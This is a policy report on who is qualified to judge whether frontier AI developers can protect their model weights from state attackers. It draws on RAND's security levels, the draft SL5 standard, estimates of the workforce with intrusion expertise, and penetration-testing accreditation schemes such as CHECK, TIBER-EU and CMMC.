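# Who is competent to judge frontier AI developers' resistance to state attackers

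## What has to be judged, and what an assessor must know

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Months of training produce a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. Frontier developers make public commitments about how well they will protect the weights, and some of these cover the hardest case, theft by a foreign state. An assessor is a person or firm outside the developer who judges whether the protection is as good as the developer claims.

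Weights attract thieves because most of a model's cost goes into producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

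States have a further motive to attack AI developers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect models that can automate AI research to speed up AI progress, with large effects on the economy and the balance of power. A state might steal such a model for its own use, or sabotage it to keep a rival from having it.

Regulators, governments, customers and insurers all have to take a developer's word that its weights are safe. The EU's Code of Practice has a Safety and Security Chapter for the companies behind the most advanced models on the EU market, which included the makers of o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro when the final text came out, according to *AI Act Documents*. Governments worry about an adversary getting hold of a dangerous model. A customer that builds its business on a model wants the supplier to keep its main asset, and an insurer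 that covers the developer has to price the loss.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

The vocabulary for these claims comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its team interviewed 32 experts, among them six national-security officials and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. A class describes a single operation: how many people work on it, for how long, with what money and what head start. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs against it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

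| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Head start | Typical attacker | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skill, several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
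| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | State-sponsored group, foreign intelligence agency | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

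A state attacker is an intelligence or military service, or a group working for one, that breaks into computer systems or recruits insiders. The same service can appear in either of the bottom two rows. A leading cyber power can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A service operating at OC5 is a top-tier state attacker. A developer that claims SL4 is therefore partly assuming that no foreign service will make it one of those few targets, which it has no way to check.

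The assurance each level offers also weakens towards the top of the scale. RAND defined an SL4 system as one that can "likely" thwart most standard operations by leading institutions, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

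RAND's benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures a system at that level would have. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND warned that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They are based on an analysis of 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer with superb network security can still lose the weights through a forgotten second copy. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5, and an assessor who has only dealt with criminals may never have encountered any of them.

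The scale is now two years old and needs to be applied with some care, because it measures attackers by their people and money, and AI is changing what a few people can do with a little money. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen especially those attackers with fewer resources. If he is right, ten professionals with $1 million will be able to do more than they could in 2024, and a system that met SL3 then may no longer meet it.

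The level also depends on what the developer is protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind a model, and now write WSL for weights and ISL for insights. They think a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. An assessor told only "SL4" should ask whether it covers weights, insights or both.

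### The SL5 Task Force and its standard

RAND's SL5 benchmark included measures that nobody had yet developed. A non-profit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has been working on them since March 2025. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to give American AI labs the option of putting SL5 into effect within months of deciding to. Contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, so some of the people who would have to meet the standard helped shape it.

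Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1, a preliminary draft, in March 2026. It has 43 controls (single required measures) in ten families, written as additions to SP 800-53, the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers only what a developer must start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and vetting programmes. SL5 also requires most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, but the draft leaves those to later versions, so a developer could meet all 43 controls and still be well short of SL5.

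Assessing what the draft already contains requires several professions. The draft places the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Rooms must follow the construction rules that US intelligence agencies apply to their own secure facilities, with shielding against stray electronic emissions. AI chips must keep the weights hidden even from the server that hosts the chips. Employees must undergo five tiers of vetting, and suppliers must undergo continuous assessment.

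An outsider can check some of this at a desk. The draft requires a physical cap on the data leaving an enclave, low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be useful, even if nobody noticed the attempt. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take roughly 285 years to leak. RAND advises assuming that a thief might need only a tenth of the file or less, but even a tenth would take 28 years. It is harder to judge whether the data could leave the room some other way, because that depends on what states are able to do.

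It remains unsettled who should do the judging. For secure rooms, Thiergart and colleagues make the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority. They leave open whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, and they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. In a separate study of security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND lists verification as one of four elements a compliance regime needs. The Thiergart draft contains little on verification so far.

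### Tradecraft

Tradecraft means the working methods of state attackers, much of it secret. For an assessor's purposes it has four categories:

- Unpublished software flaws, often called zero-days: weaknesses that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't repaired.
- Recruited insiders: employees or contractors who help a foreign service, willingly or under pressure.
- Tampered hardware: equipment that someone altered before or after it reached the developer.
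- Physical and signals collection: entry to premises, eavesdropping, and the capture of communications or of emissions from equipment.

The categories of attack are public knowledge, and RAND found real-world cases for the vast majority of its 38 attack vectors. But few people outside intelligence services know which flaws a service can currently exploit, which people it is approaching, or what equipment it can defeat. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence.

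An assessor without this knowledge will tend to be too optimistic. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who reasons from public cases starts with a biased sample. Rating a system by what a break-in would cost, as security professionals often do, also tends to overstate its security. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has it from an earlier operation can use it again for much less.

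### Five kinds of assessment

"Security assessment" can mean quite different jobs. One rule in RAND's SL3 benchmark, for example, requires several people, including a key executive, to approve each full copy of the weights before anyone makes it.

A control audit checks that listed security measures exist and operate. The auditor reads the rule requiring approval for copies, picks some copies from the log and checks that they were approved. An ordinary penetration test is an authorized attempt to break in with widely known techniques. Here the tester tries to make a copy without approval. A threat-led test is an authorized attack on live systems that imitates a particular kind of attacker, based on intelligence about it. The testers might know how a certain intelligence service got around approval systems elsewhere and try the same methods on this one.

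An architecture review examines whether anything else in the design would keep an intruder who controls the approval software from reaching the weights. A counter-intelligence review of staff examines whether a foreign service could recruit the approvers or plant its own people among them, and whether anyone would notice. The auditor's sample may not reveal this, because every approval in it can be in order even when two of the approvers work for the same foreign service.

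One profession rarely covers all these jobs. In the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, architecture review and penetration testing are ways to test software, while insider threats belong to a separate programme. That programme draws on personnel records because some insider crimes follow months of visible trouble at work, and it needs lawyers because monitoring employees raises privacy problems.

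| Assessment | Knowledge it needs | What public sources teach | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control audit | Control catalogues, sampling of evidence, how AI developers run their systems | Nearly all of it; NIST's catalogue and RAND's benchmarks are free to read | The developer's own records |
| Ordinary penetration test | Known flaws, common attack tools, cloud and AI software | Most of it, given practice | Flaws that nobody has published |
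| Threat-led test | How a particular service chooses targets, gets in and stays hidden; safe testing of live systems | Older operations that investigators exposed | Current methods, and operations that never came to light |
| Architecture review | Networks, cryptography, chips, secure buildings, AI training | Design principles and most of the engineering | Chip makers' internal designs; which hardware and shielding states can defeat |
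| Counter-intelligence review of staff | How services recruit and plant people, interviewing, employment and privacy law | Court cases, vetting questionnaires, warning signs | Whom services are approaching now; government files on individuals |

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. A developer can open its records to an auditor by contract, and a chip maker can do the same with its designs. But a contract with a developer can't give the auditor access to information that an intelligence service declines to share.

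### Which skills for which claim

RAND's benchmarks describe the experience a developer's own testers and security staff should have. An outsider who judges their work almost certainly needs at least as much.

To judge an SL3 claim, an assessor must be able to audit controls, review the design and run a penetration test well above the ordinary standard. RAND's benchmark specifies an elite external team with substantial funding and access to design and code, which also tests what an insider could do. It specifies that the security team should have concrete experience with advanced persistent threats, which are skilled intruders, many of them states, who stay inside a network for long periods. The counter-intelligence work is modest at this level, because the likely insider is a disgruntled employee or an industrial spy, and it consists mainly of checking that the developer's insider-threat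 programme works.

SL4 also calls for first-hand knowledge of intelligence services and for the threat-led test. RAND lists "experience dealing with intelligence agencies" under testing, and expects the security team to be able to find zero-days itself. Testers should also try to steal the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. The architecture reviewer has to understand hardware in depth, because at SL4 RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The benchmark also includes vetting investors and occasionally testing employees' integrity. A judge with no counter-intelligence background would struggle to tell whether such a programme was serious or existed only on paper.

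An SL5 claim needs all five kinds of assessment, from people whose knowledge of tradecraft is current. For SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most secret compartmented information, and for formal verification (mathematical proof of correct design) of key hardware. An assessor who knows only public sources can still reject an SL5 claim, since one stray copy of the weights on an ordinary server is enough to disprove it. Supporting the claim is much harder, because OC5 attackers by definition have expertise years ahead of anything public. Someone on the assessing team must have firsthand knowledge of that expertise or help from an agency that does.

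## Where knowledge of state intrusion methods is held, and by how many people

Most people with first-hand knowledge of top-tier state intrusions work for governments, which don't publish the number. The others work for contractors, security firms, cloud companies and AI developers. What each person knows depends heavily on their job, because planning an intrusion, cleaning up after one and monitoring thousands of customers for them teach different things.

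### Offensive services

People who plan intrusions know which software flaws their service keeps for use, how it chooses a way in and how long it will wait. They also know which defences made them give up, which is probably the most useful thing an assessor could learn from them. This is very hard to learn elsewhere because an abandoned operation leaves little for the victim to find.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) hacks foreign networks, intercepts communications and breaks codes. In Defense One's *At NSA, a leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten operations and morale* (2025), a former senior official describes analysts who cultivate contacts on dark-web forums for months so they are ready when a target makes a mistake. NSA keeps its staff numbers secret. The best public figure is around 39,000 civilian and military employees, from a 2024 document on a State of Maryland website,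 according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). That total includes administrators as well as hackers. Matthew Aid, writing in Foreign Policy in 2013, put NSA's elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, at more than 1,000 military and civilian staff.

US Cyber Command, the military's counterpart to NSA, shares a commander with it. The command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Some of its people also see attacks from the defender's side. Rudd told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that the command is in daily contact with state-sponsored attackers. In 2025 it ran more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions, in which teams look for intruders on a foreign partner's networks. Rudd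 also called the force "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

The most thorough public count of military cyber staff is *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. At the end of 2024, the Defense Department had 60,763 military and civilian staff and 9,501 contractors in units that conduct cyberspace operations. Of these, 14,542 staff and 6,285 contractors were in units aligned with Cyber Command. Both totals include attackers, defenders and people who keep ordinary military networks running. The department had no ready way to identify its own cyber staff, so GAO sent questionnaires to 134 organizations and found 360 more in the process.

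The Cipher Brief reported that the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of Cyber Command that confronts foreign attackers directly, had 39 teams and about 2,000 people. Those figures are more than two years old.

Britain publishes less. In December 2023, GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, had its lowest headcount in three years, partly because of slow hiring and private-sector salaries, according to The Record's *GCHQ shrinks amid recruitment and retention challenges*. But the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes considerable growth since 2013 at all the bodies the committee oversees, though the committee can't publish details for every one of them. There is no public count of the people who carry out intrusions for Britain, and there appears to be none for France or Germany.

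### Defensive agencies

The main civilian defenders are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Britain, ANSSI in France and the BSI in Germany. Their staff see what intruders left behind in ministries, power companies and telecoms networks, and how long the intruders went unnoticed. They know a lot about how defences fail in practice, but much less about operations that nobody detected, unless an intelligence service tells them.

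The NCSC is better placed than ANSSI, the BSI or CISA to know state intrusion methods because it is part of GCHQ, where its analysts work in the same organization as people who attack foreign networks. ANSSI and the BSI are separate from their countries' intelligence services. ANSSI employs several hundred people and the BSI well over a thousand, but most of their work has little to do with the most capable attackers. CISA had 3,732 posts before the cuts of 2025.

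### Contractors and national laboratories

Three in ten people in Cyber Command's units are private contractors. GAO counted only people working inside military units, not engineers who build intrusion tools on company premises, and no public count of those engineers exists.

Some of the US national laboratories, which private organizations run for the Energy Department, have spent decades protecting nuclear weapons and materials. Their engineers understand tampered hardware, armed break-ins and staff vetting. An SL5 assessment needs these skills, and few network specialists have them. The laboratories don't publish how many of their people work in these areas.

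### Security firms, cloud companies and AI developers

Victims call in incident-response firms after a break-in. Threat-intelligence firms collect malware and track the servers that attackers use. Both kinds of firm can compare victims and recognise when the same intruder has attacked more than one, which a single victim can't do. Cyber Command helps them, since its hunt-forward missions often end with a public release of malware samples.

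Large cloud companies watch for attacks across many customer accounts, so a login that looks harmless at one company may stand out when it appears at forty. They also run the data centres where many AI models are trained and used. They therefore know a good deal about the systems an assessor would have to judge, but this also means they are often judging their own work.

A developer's security team sees attacks on the company's model weights, and it knows where the copies are and which rules the researchers ignore. Outsiders rarely know any of this. But the team sees only attacks on its own company, and it may never learn that an intelligence service that failed there succeeded elsewhere with the same method.

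None of these companies publishes how many of its staff have worked against top-tier attackers. The SL5 Task Force gives some idea of the group with this knowledge. It has about 50 participants from AI labs, national security, data centres, chip makers and security research, but they joined a project and were not selected as a sample of the field.

### What they may tell a regulator

| Holder | Can usually share | Can't share without permission |
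|---|---|---|
| Offensive services | Public advisories | Flaws in stock, methods, targets |
| Defensive agencies | Advisories, general advice, anonymous case histories | Classified intelligence; what victims reported in confidence |
| Contractors and laboratories | Work unrelated to secret contracts | Everything their government customer classifies |
| Incident-response and threat-intelligence firms | Published research, patterns across cases | A client's name and the findings on its network |
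| Cloud companies | Statistics, descriptions of attackers | Customers' data and the contents of their accounts |
| Developers' security teams | Facts about their own systems, if the employer agrees | Classified warnings; other companies' secrets |

A regulator with a legal power to demand documents can often override a confidentiality clause in a contract, but not classification, which binds people even after they leave government. Classified material may go only to someone who holds a security clearance (a government's permission to see such information) and needs it for official work.

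Anyone given classified information about state intrusion methods also has to be able to store it securely. The Intelligence and Security Committee is the only committee of the UK Parliament with regular access to this kind of material, because it has suitable computers, storage and vetted staff. The Business and Trade Committee is responsible for scrutinising a unit that vets foreign investment for security risks, but it can't routinely handle the classified information involved. An AI regulator without vetted staff would be in the same position. Even the Intelligence and Security Committee has had too few staff to bring in specialists. Its office fell from an allocation of 15.1 full-time staff to 9 in 2024/25, although the government has since agreed to an increase.

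Whistleblower law offers little help. Wagner (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements don't comply with that law and that the agency routinely fails to teach workers their rights. Better wording in the agreements would protect staff who report wrongdoing through approved channels, but not a former NSA hacker who merely thinks a developer's SL4 claim is naive and so has no wrongdoing to report.

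Regulators are left with published warnings and verdicts given without reasons. In September 2026 NSA and other agencies warned that AI companies based in China were distilling US frontier models, meaning that they trained their own models on the US models' outputs. A regulator can learn from this who is interested, but very little about whether a particular data centre would keep them out. A former insider may be able to say "I wouldn't accept this design" without giving the reason. That verdict can be valuable, but a regulator has no way to check it and would struggle to defend it in court.

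### Departures and cuts in 2025 and 2026

CISA lost the largest share of its people. The White House proposed in mid-2025 to cut it from 3,732 posts to 2,649, a fall of 29%, and Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* (2025) reported that the agency had already shrunk to that level. Roughly 174 people had taken the first buyout offer and about 600 the second. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) reported that by January 2026 more than a third of the workforce had left and the agency had less capacity to hunt for intruders. GAO found that 22 major federal agencies together shrank by a little over 11% between December 2024 and January 2026. The standards agency NIST, whose control catalogue underlies the draft SL5 standard, shrank by 17%, according to AIP.

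It is unclear how much knowledge these people took with them. CISA's then acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress in January 2026 that "we have the staff that we need" (Cybersecurity Dive). Democratic lawmakers disagreed and in August asked GAO to investigate. A headcount doesn't show what CISA lost when people such as David Stern left. He was the driving force behind a programme of ransomware warnings, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

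CISA's own plans suggest it had cut too far. By September a new acting director, Nick Andersen, was preparing to bring in about 250 people to rebuild core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). They were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Meanwhile, the administration was proposing to cut up to $707 million from the agency's next budget (Axios, 2026, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*).

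NSA's losses were proportionally smaller but probably matter more here. It shed about 2,000 people in 2025, around 5% of the Maryland figure. It was ordered to cut 8% of its civilian staff, a group that includes offensive and defensive operators, according to The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles*. Nobody outside the agency knows how many of those who left were hackers. Defense One's sources couldn't say how many core specialists remained, and one described the teams supporting deployed hunters as depleted.

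NSA then began to reorganize. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency planned five new mission centers, with work starting in October 2026. Tailored Access Operations moves under a new director for global intelligence. *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* (Francis, 2026) repeats a former official's remark about the agency from the Washington Post: "They are begging people to come back, especially leaders." This is a single anonymous source, but the remark suggests that anyone recruiting former NSA leaders as assessors may be competing with NSA for them.

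In the short run, the cuts may help an oversight body that wants to hire. Defense One's sources said that people leaving NSA found the job market saturated and their specialised skills a poor match for what companies wanted. Judging a developer's defences against states is one of the few civilian jobs that would use those skills. The longer-run effect is worse, because the former insiders of the 2030s will come from today's junior staff. Rob Joyce, a former NSA director of cybersecurity, told Congress in March 2025 that dismissing probationary employees would "destroy a pipeline of top talent" (Vicens, 2025).

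### How many people could do the job

No government or company has published a count of the people who could judge a developer's resistance to top-tier attackers. The US military would struggle to count even those in its own ranks. An earlier GAO report found that the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps didn't track cyber staff by work role, so they couldn't say how many people operated inside other countries' networks.

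The estimate below covers only the United States. "Hands-on experience" means having planned, carried out or directly fought operations of the kind RAND calls OC5.

| Group | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| All security workers | Rough order of magnitude | 1 to 1.5 million |
| Those with a clearance | The 70,000 people in military cyber units, plus 30,000 to 130,000 at other agencies and contractors | 100,000 to 200,000 |
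| Those in government service with hands-on experience | 5 to 15% of the 20,827 people in Cyber Command's units, plus 2 to 5% of NSA's 39,000 | 1,800 to 5,100 |
| Those with the same experience who left in the past five years | 5 to 10% leave each year | 450 to 2,500 |
| Those free to assess a developer | 10 to 20% of the leavers | 45 to 500 |

All the percentages are guesses. The first two rows only show how steeply the numbers fall, and the later rows are based on the GAO and NSA figures instead. The shares with hands-on experience are low because a post in a cyber unit is weak evidence of skill. All 133 of Cyber Command's mission teams had once reported full capability, but GAO's *DOD Training* (2019) found that many were short of trained people in November 2018.

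The last two rows exclude serving staff because they aren't free to take the work. About 80 to 90% of the Cyber Mission Force is in uniform, according to Legis1's summary of a 2026 hearing. An agency could lend some serving staff, but that is separate from hiring. The rows also exclude most people who have left. Some have joined AI developers or firms with ties to them, others want more money than an assessor can pay, and others have retired or changed fields.

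The result is between 45 and 500 people, with a middle value of about 150. Including former staff of allied services would raise the total, perhaps substantially, although many of them couldn't get an American clearance. On the same assumptions, between 40 and 100 of the 2,000 people who left NSA in 2025 have hands-on experience, not accounting for whether they are available.

The share of leavers who are free is the most uncertain number and the easiest to change. Better pay or more workable conflict-of-interest rules could double it within a year or two, whereas a new operator needs years of training and practice.

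### How fast the knowledge ages

The table counts people who left up to five years ago. If their knowledge stays useful for only two years, the range falls to about 20 to 200 people.

Some of this knowledge goes out of date very quickly. A stolen password or an unpublished flaw may be worthless a week after an insider leaves, because the owner has changed the password or the software maker has fixed the flaw. NSA is constantly developing new ways to break into systems, according to Defense One, and contacts fade once the analyst who cultivated them is gone. Someone who left a service in 2022 can't reliably judge what it can break into today.

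The working habits behind those operations change more slowly. The former official who described months of patient waiting was talking about how a service thinks, which changes in software do little to alter. Someone who has done such work knows that an attacker will go through a supplier or a bored administrator when a direct attack is too difficult. Methods of recruiting insiders have also changed less than software has. Five-year-old experience is probably still good enough for an architecture review or a counter-intelligence review of staff, but a threat-led test that imitates a particular service's current methods requires a tester with fresh intelligence.

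AI makes the problem worse. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI. Someone who left before that change may now be badly wrong about how many people an operation needs and how long it takes, and RAND's attacker classes depend on those quantities.

Reservists could be a partial answer, since they hold civilian jobs and return to operations from time to time. Cyber Command already works with activated reservists every day, and Rudd wants to use more of them. Katie Sutton, a senior Pentagon official, called the reserves "a nut we just haven't fully cracked yet" at the hearing that Legis1 summarised. A reservist working for the regulator would still be under the same secrecy rules and would also owe loyalty to a military command.

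### What AI tools make less scarce

A reasonable objection to counting people is that AI models can now do some of the work. They find software flaws, including unpublished ones, which until recently only a small number of specialists could do reliably. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes) warned that AI was shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used in an attack, ExecutiveGov reported. In October the NSA and the FBI described attackers linked to the Chinese government who combined automated and hands-on hacking tools to steal sensitive data.

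The objection is right about software flaws. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team that can find zero-days, and an assessor can now get much of that ability by running a strong model on the developer's code. Knowing which flaws a particular intelligence service has also matters less. If flaws are easy to find, the assessor should assume that a state has one for every exposed program and ask whether the weights would still be secure if the state used it, an analysis that an engineer without a clearance can do.

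AI models that read code are much less useful for judging the rest of tradecraft. Nevo reprints RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, of which seven involve physical access and five involve people, through bribes, extortion, planted job candidates and pressure on the organization. A model that reads code can reveal little about whether a technician is in debt and has befriended someone at an embassy. Models can help to check chip designs and analyse emissions, but someone has to know which methods states have already used against similar equipment.

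Nevo assumes in his proposal that this gap will remain. He wants NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and deception of staff, because commercial testers can't replicate the most advanced state techniques. AI has probably narrowed the gap in software since then. An assessor with a tight budget can sensibly leave most of the code review to models and ordinary engineers, and assign the few available former insiders to assess staff, hardware, buildings and the attacker's likely plan.

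## Accrediting assessors: existing schemes and what they test

A regulator or developer that finds one of these few people still needs to know whether the person is competent. Most buyers can't test that themselves, so they rely on accreditation, a scheme's formal recognition that an assessor has the required skill and procedures. There appears to be no scheme yet for judging an AI developer's defences against states, but several cover related work. CHECK, CREST and CBEST in Britain and TIBER-EU in the EU deal with people who can attack a system, while FedRAMP and CMMC in the United States deal mainly with people who can audit one.

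### CHECK and the CREST exams

Under its CHECK scheme, Britain's NCSC approves companies to run penetration tests on public-sector systems and critical national infrastructure (NCSC, *CHECK penetration testing*). *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025) says that a CHECK company must test government systems that hold classified data, and that any other organization may use one.

Individual testers start with a practical exam. The Cyber Scheme, an examining body, offers a team-leader exam, and testers who pass it or an equivalent can apply for a "Principal" title in security testing. Only people with that title or a higher one can lead a CHECK team, according to The Cyber Scheme (2025). Junior testers need the lower "Practitioner" title. The UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, sets the standards for both titles. CREST, an industry body, offers equivalent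 exams in testing networks and web applications. It warns that a pass "merely demonstrates technical competence", and NCSC still decides whom to admit.

Companies apply separately, and NCSC opens applications only from time to time. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider*, a company needs a basic security certificate for the systems that hold customers' data, at least one qualified team leader, and two recent test reports written by a proposed leader. All testers must hold SC clearance, which is a level below the vetting GCHQ requires of its own staff.

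Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), members must then test regularly, report to NCSC every year and send each team leader to at least two NCSC masterclasses or events a year. Every customer contract must let the member pass its test report to NCSC. This is probably the scheme's best feature, because NCSC can read what its members found and give them feedback. A company that lets its security certificate lapse no longer meets the standard. Neither do testers who passed an exam years ago but never obtained a title, because NCSC's November 2024 rules replaced approved exams with titles. Cradduck says the new rule started in 2025 for team leaders and gives March 2026 as the deadline for junior testers.

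CHECK doesn't test whether testers can imitate a top-tier state attacker. The personnel rules set no minimum years of experience and don't mention state attackers. Testers must look for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within a scope agreed with the customer, which is reasonable for a ministry's website but a low standard for model weights. A customer can name an intelligence service as the threat, but its CHECK team may never have dealt with one. NCSC, as part of GCHQ, could judge whether a team can imitate such an attacker. The exams probably draw on little of GCHQ's knowledge, though, because commercial testers without access to secrets have to be able to pass them.

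The exams have also leaked. In August 2020 someone posted folders of notes on CREST exams to GitHub, a code-sharing site. NCC Group, one of Britain's largest testing firms, acknowledged that some of its own training material had leaked, and CREST opened an investigation. A practical exam measures very little if candidates know in advance what is in it. And now that AI models can find many software flaws, a pass is weaker evidence of what the tester would add to an assessment.

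### CBEST, TIBER-EU and the EU's rules for banks

The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to put large financial firms through threat-led tests. An intelligence provider works out which attacker the testers should imitate. The Bank said at the time that the tests would draw on threat intelligence from both government and companies. Few firms have CBEST accreditation. Pen Test Partners (2026), an accredited firm, advertises itself as one of "just a few" and says the status brings it under the Bank's regulation.

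The European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU, a framework that national authorities adapt for their own financial sectors. The EU then made such tests compulsory for many large financial firms through DORA, its law on the sector's digital resilience. The technical standards are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which mirrors TIBER-EU and is unusually specific about who may do the work:

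| Requirement | Threat intelligence provider | External testers |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5 years in threat intelligence | 5 years in penetration and red team testing |
| Rest of the minimum team | One person with 2 years | Two people with 2 years each |
| References from earlier work | 3 | 5 |
| Earlier assignments, counted across the team | 3 | 5 |
| Insurance | Professional indemnity, including misconduct and negligence | The same |

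The regulation sets no minimum amount for the insurance. It requires the intelligence staff and the testers to be separate teams if they come from the same company, and neither may be working on the bank's defences at the time.

In a test, a small control team inside the bank first picks the functions to attack and hires the two providers. It keeps their CVs, certificates and references on file. The financial authority is involved in the selection and can challenge it. Intelligence gathering typically takes about four weeks, and the attack lasts at least twelve. The bank's defenders aren't told, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. Afterwards the testers and defenders replay the attack together, and the authority issues an attestation if the test met the rules.

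The bank repeats these checks for every test, so testers have no permanent status that could lapse unnoticed. But the checks cover only documents. Unless a certificate came from a practical exam, nobody has watched the testers break into anything. When good testers are scarce, a bank may in exceptional circumstances hire providers who miss one or more of the requirements, provided it takes steps to reduce the extra risk and records them. A regulator of AI developers would need a similar exception, and with perhaps 150 suitable people in the United States, it might use that exception most of the time.

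DORA's list of skills is closer to state tradecraft than CHECK's. It includes writing exploits, breaking into buildings and deceiving staff, and the intelligence team must have geopolitical knowledge. Still, someone who has spent five years imitating ransomware gangs could qualify. The tests are also much smaller than state attacks. Three testers working for twelve weeks put in 36 person-weeks, while RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 people for a year, about 140 times as much, and its OC5 attacker has far more.

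DORA has a partial remedy, which it calls a "leg-up". If the testers get stuck, the control team can, with the authority's agreement, give them information or access so they can carry on from the next stage. At an AI developer, the control team could hand over an administrator's account on the first day, on the assumption that a state would have got one eventually. The testers would then spend their twelve weeks trying to get from that account to the weights, which is the part that matters most. Deciding which leg-ups are realistic is hard because it takes someone who knows what states can do, and the regulation doesn't require either provider to employ such a person.

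### FedRAMP and CMMC

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. A firm that wants to assess those services must first get accredited by A2LA, a private body, against an international standard for inspection bodies and some additional FedRAMP requirements. FedRAMP then decides whether to recognise the firm, and can withdraw recognition if its work is poor. A few dozen firms had this status in the mid-2020s. They mostly audit security controls against NIST's catalogue, but also run a penetration test, and the cloud company normally hires and pays them. They don't need experience of state intrusions to qualify. Approvals often took a year or more, which is FedRAMP's best-known failing, and in 2025 it began a redesign that relies more on automated evidence.

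The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's programme for checking that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. It is much better documented, largely because it has had so many problems. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and for the more important contracts an outside firm was meant to confirm that the contractor met them.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) lists twelve steps for becoming an authorised assessment firm. The firm applies to the Cyber AB, a non-profit that manages the process for the Pentagon, and pays a fee. It goes through a background check, an interview and a review for foreign ownership, control or influence. It signs a code of conduct, proves it has insurance, sets up an appeals process and pays a second fee. It must also have a certified assessor and a certified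 quality control lead, each of whom has taken several courses and exams. The Pentagon runs its own background check on people associated with the firm. DIBCAC, the Pentagon's centre for assessing contractors, also audits the firm against the 110 requirements it will later check in others.

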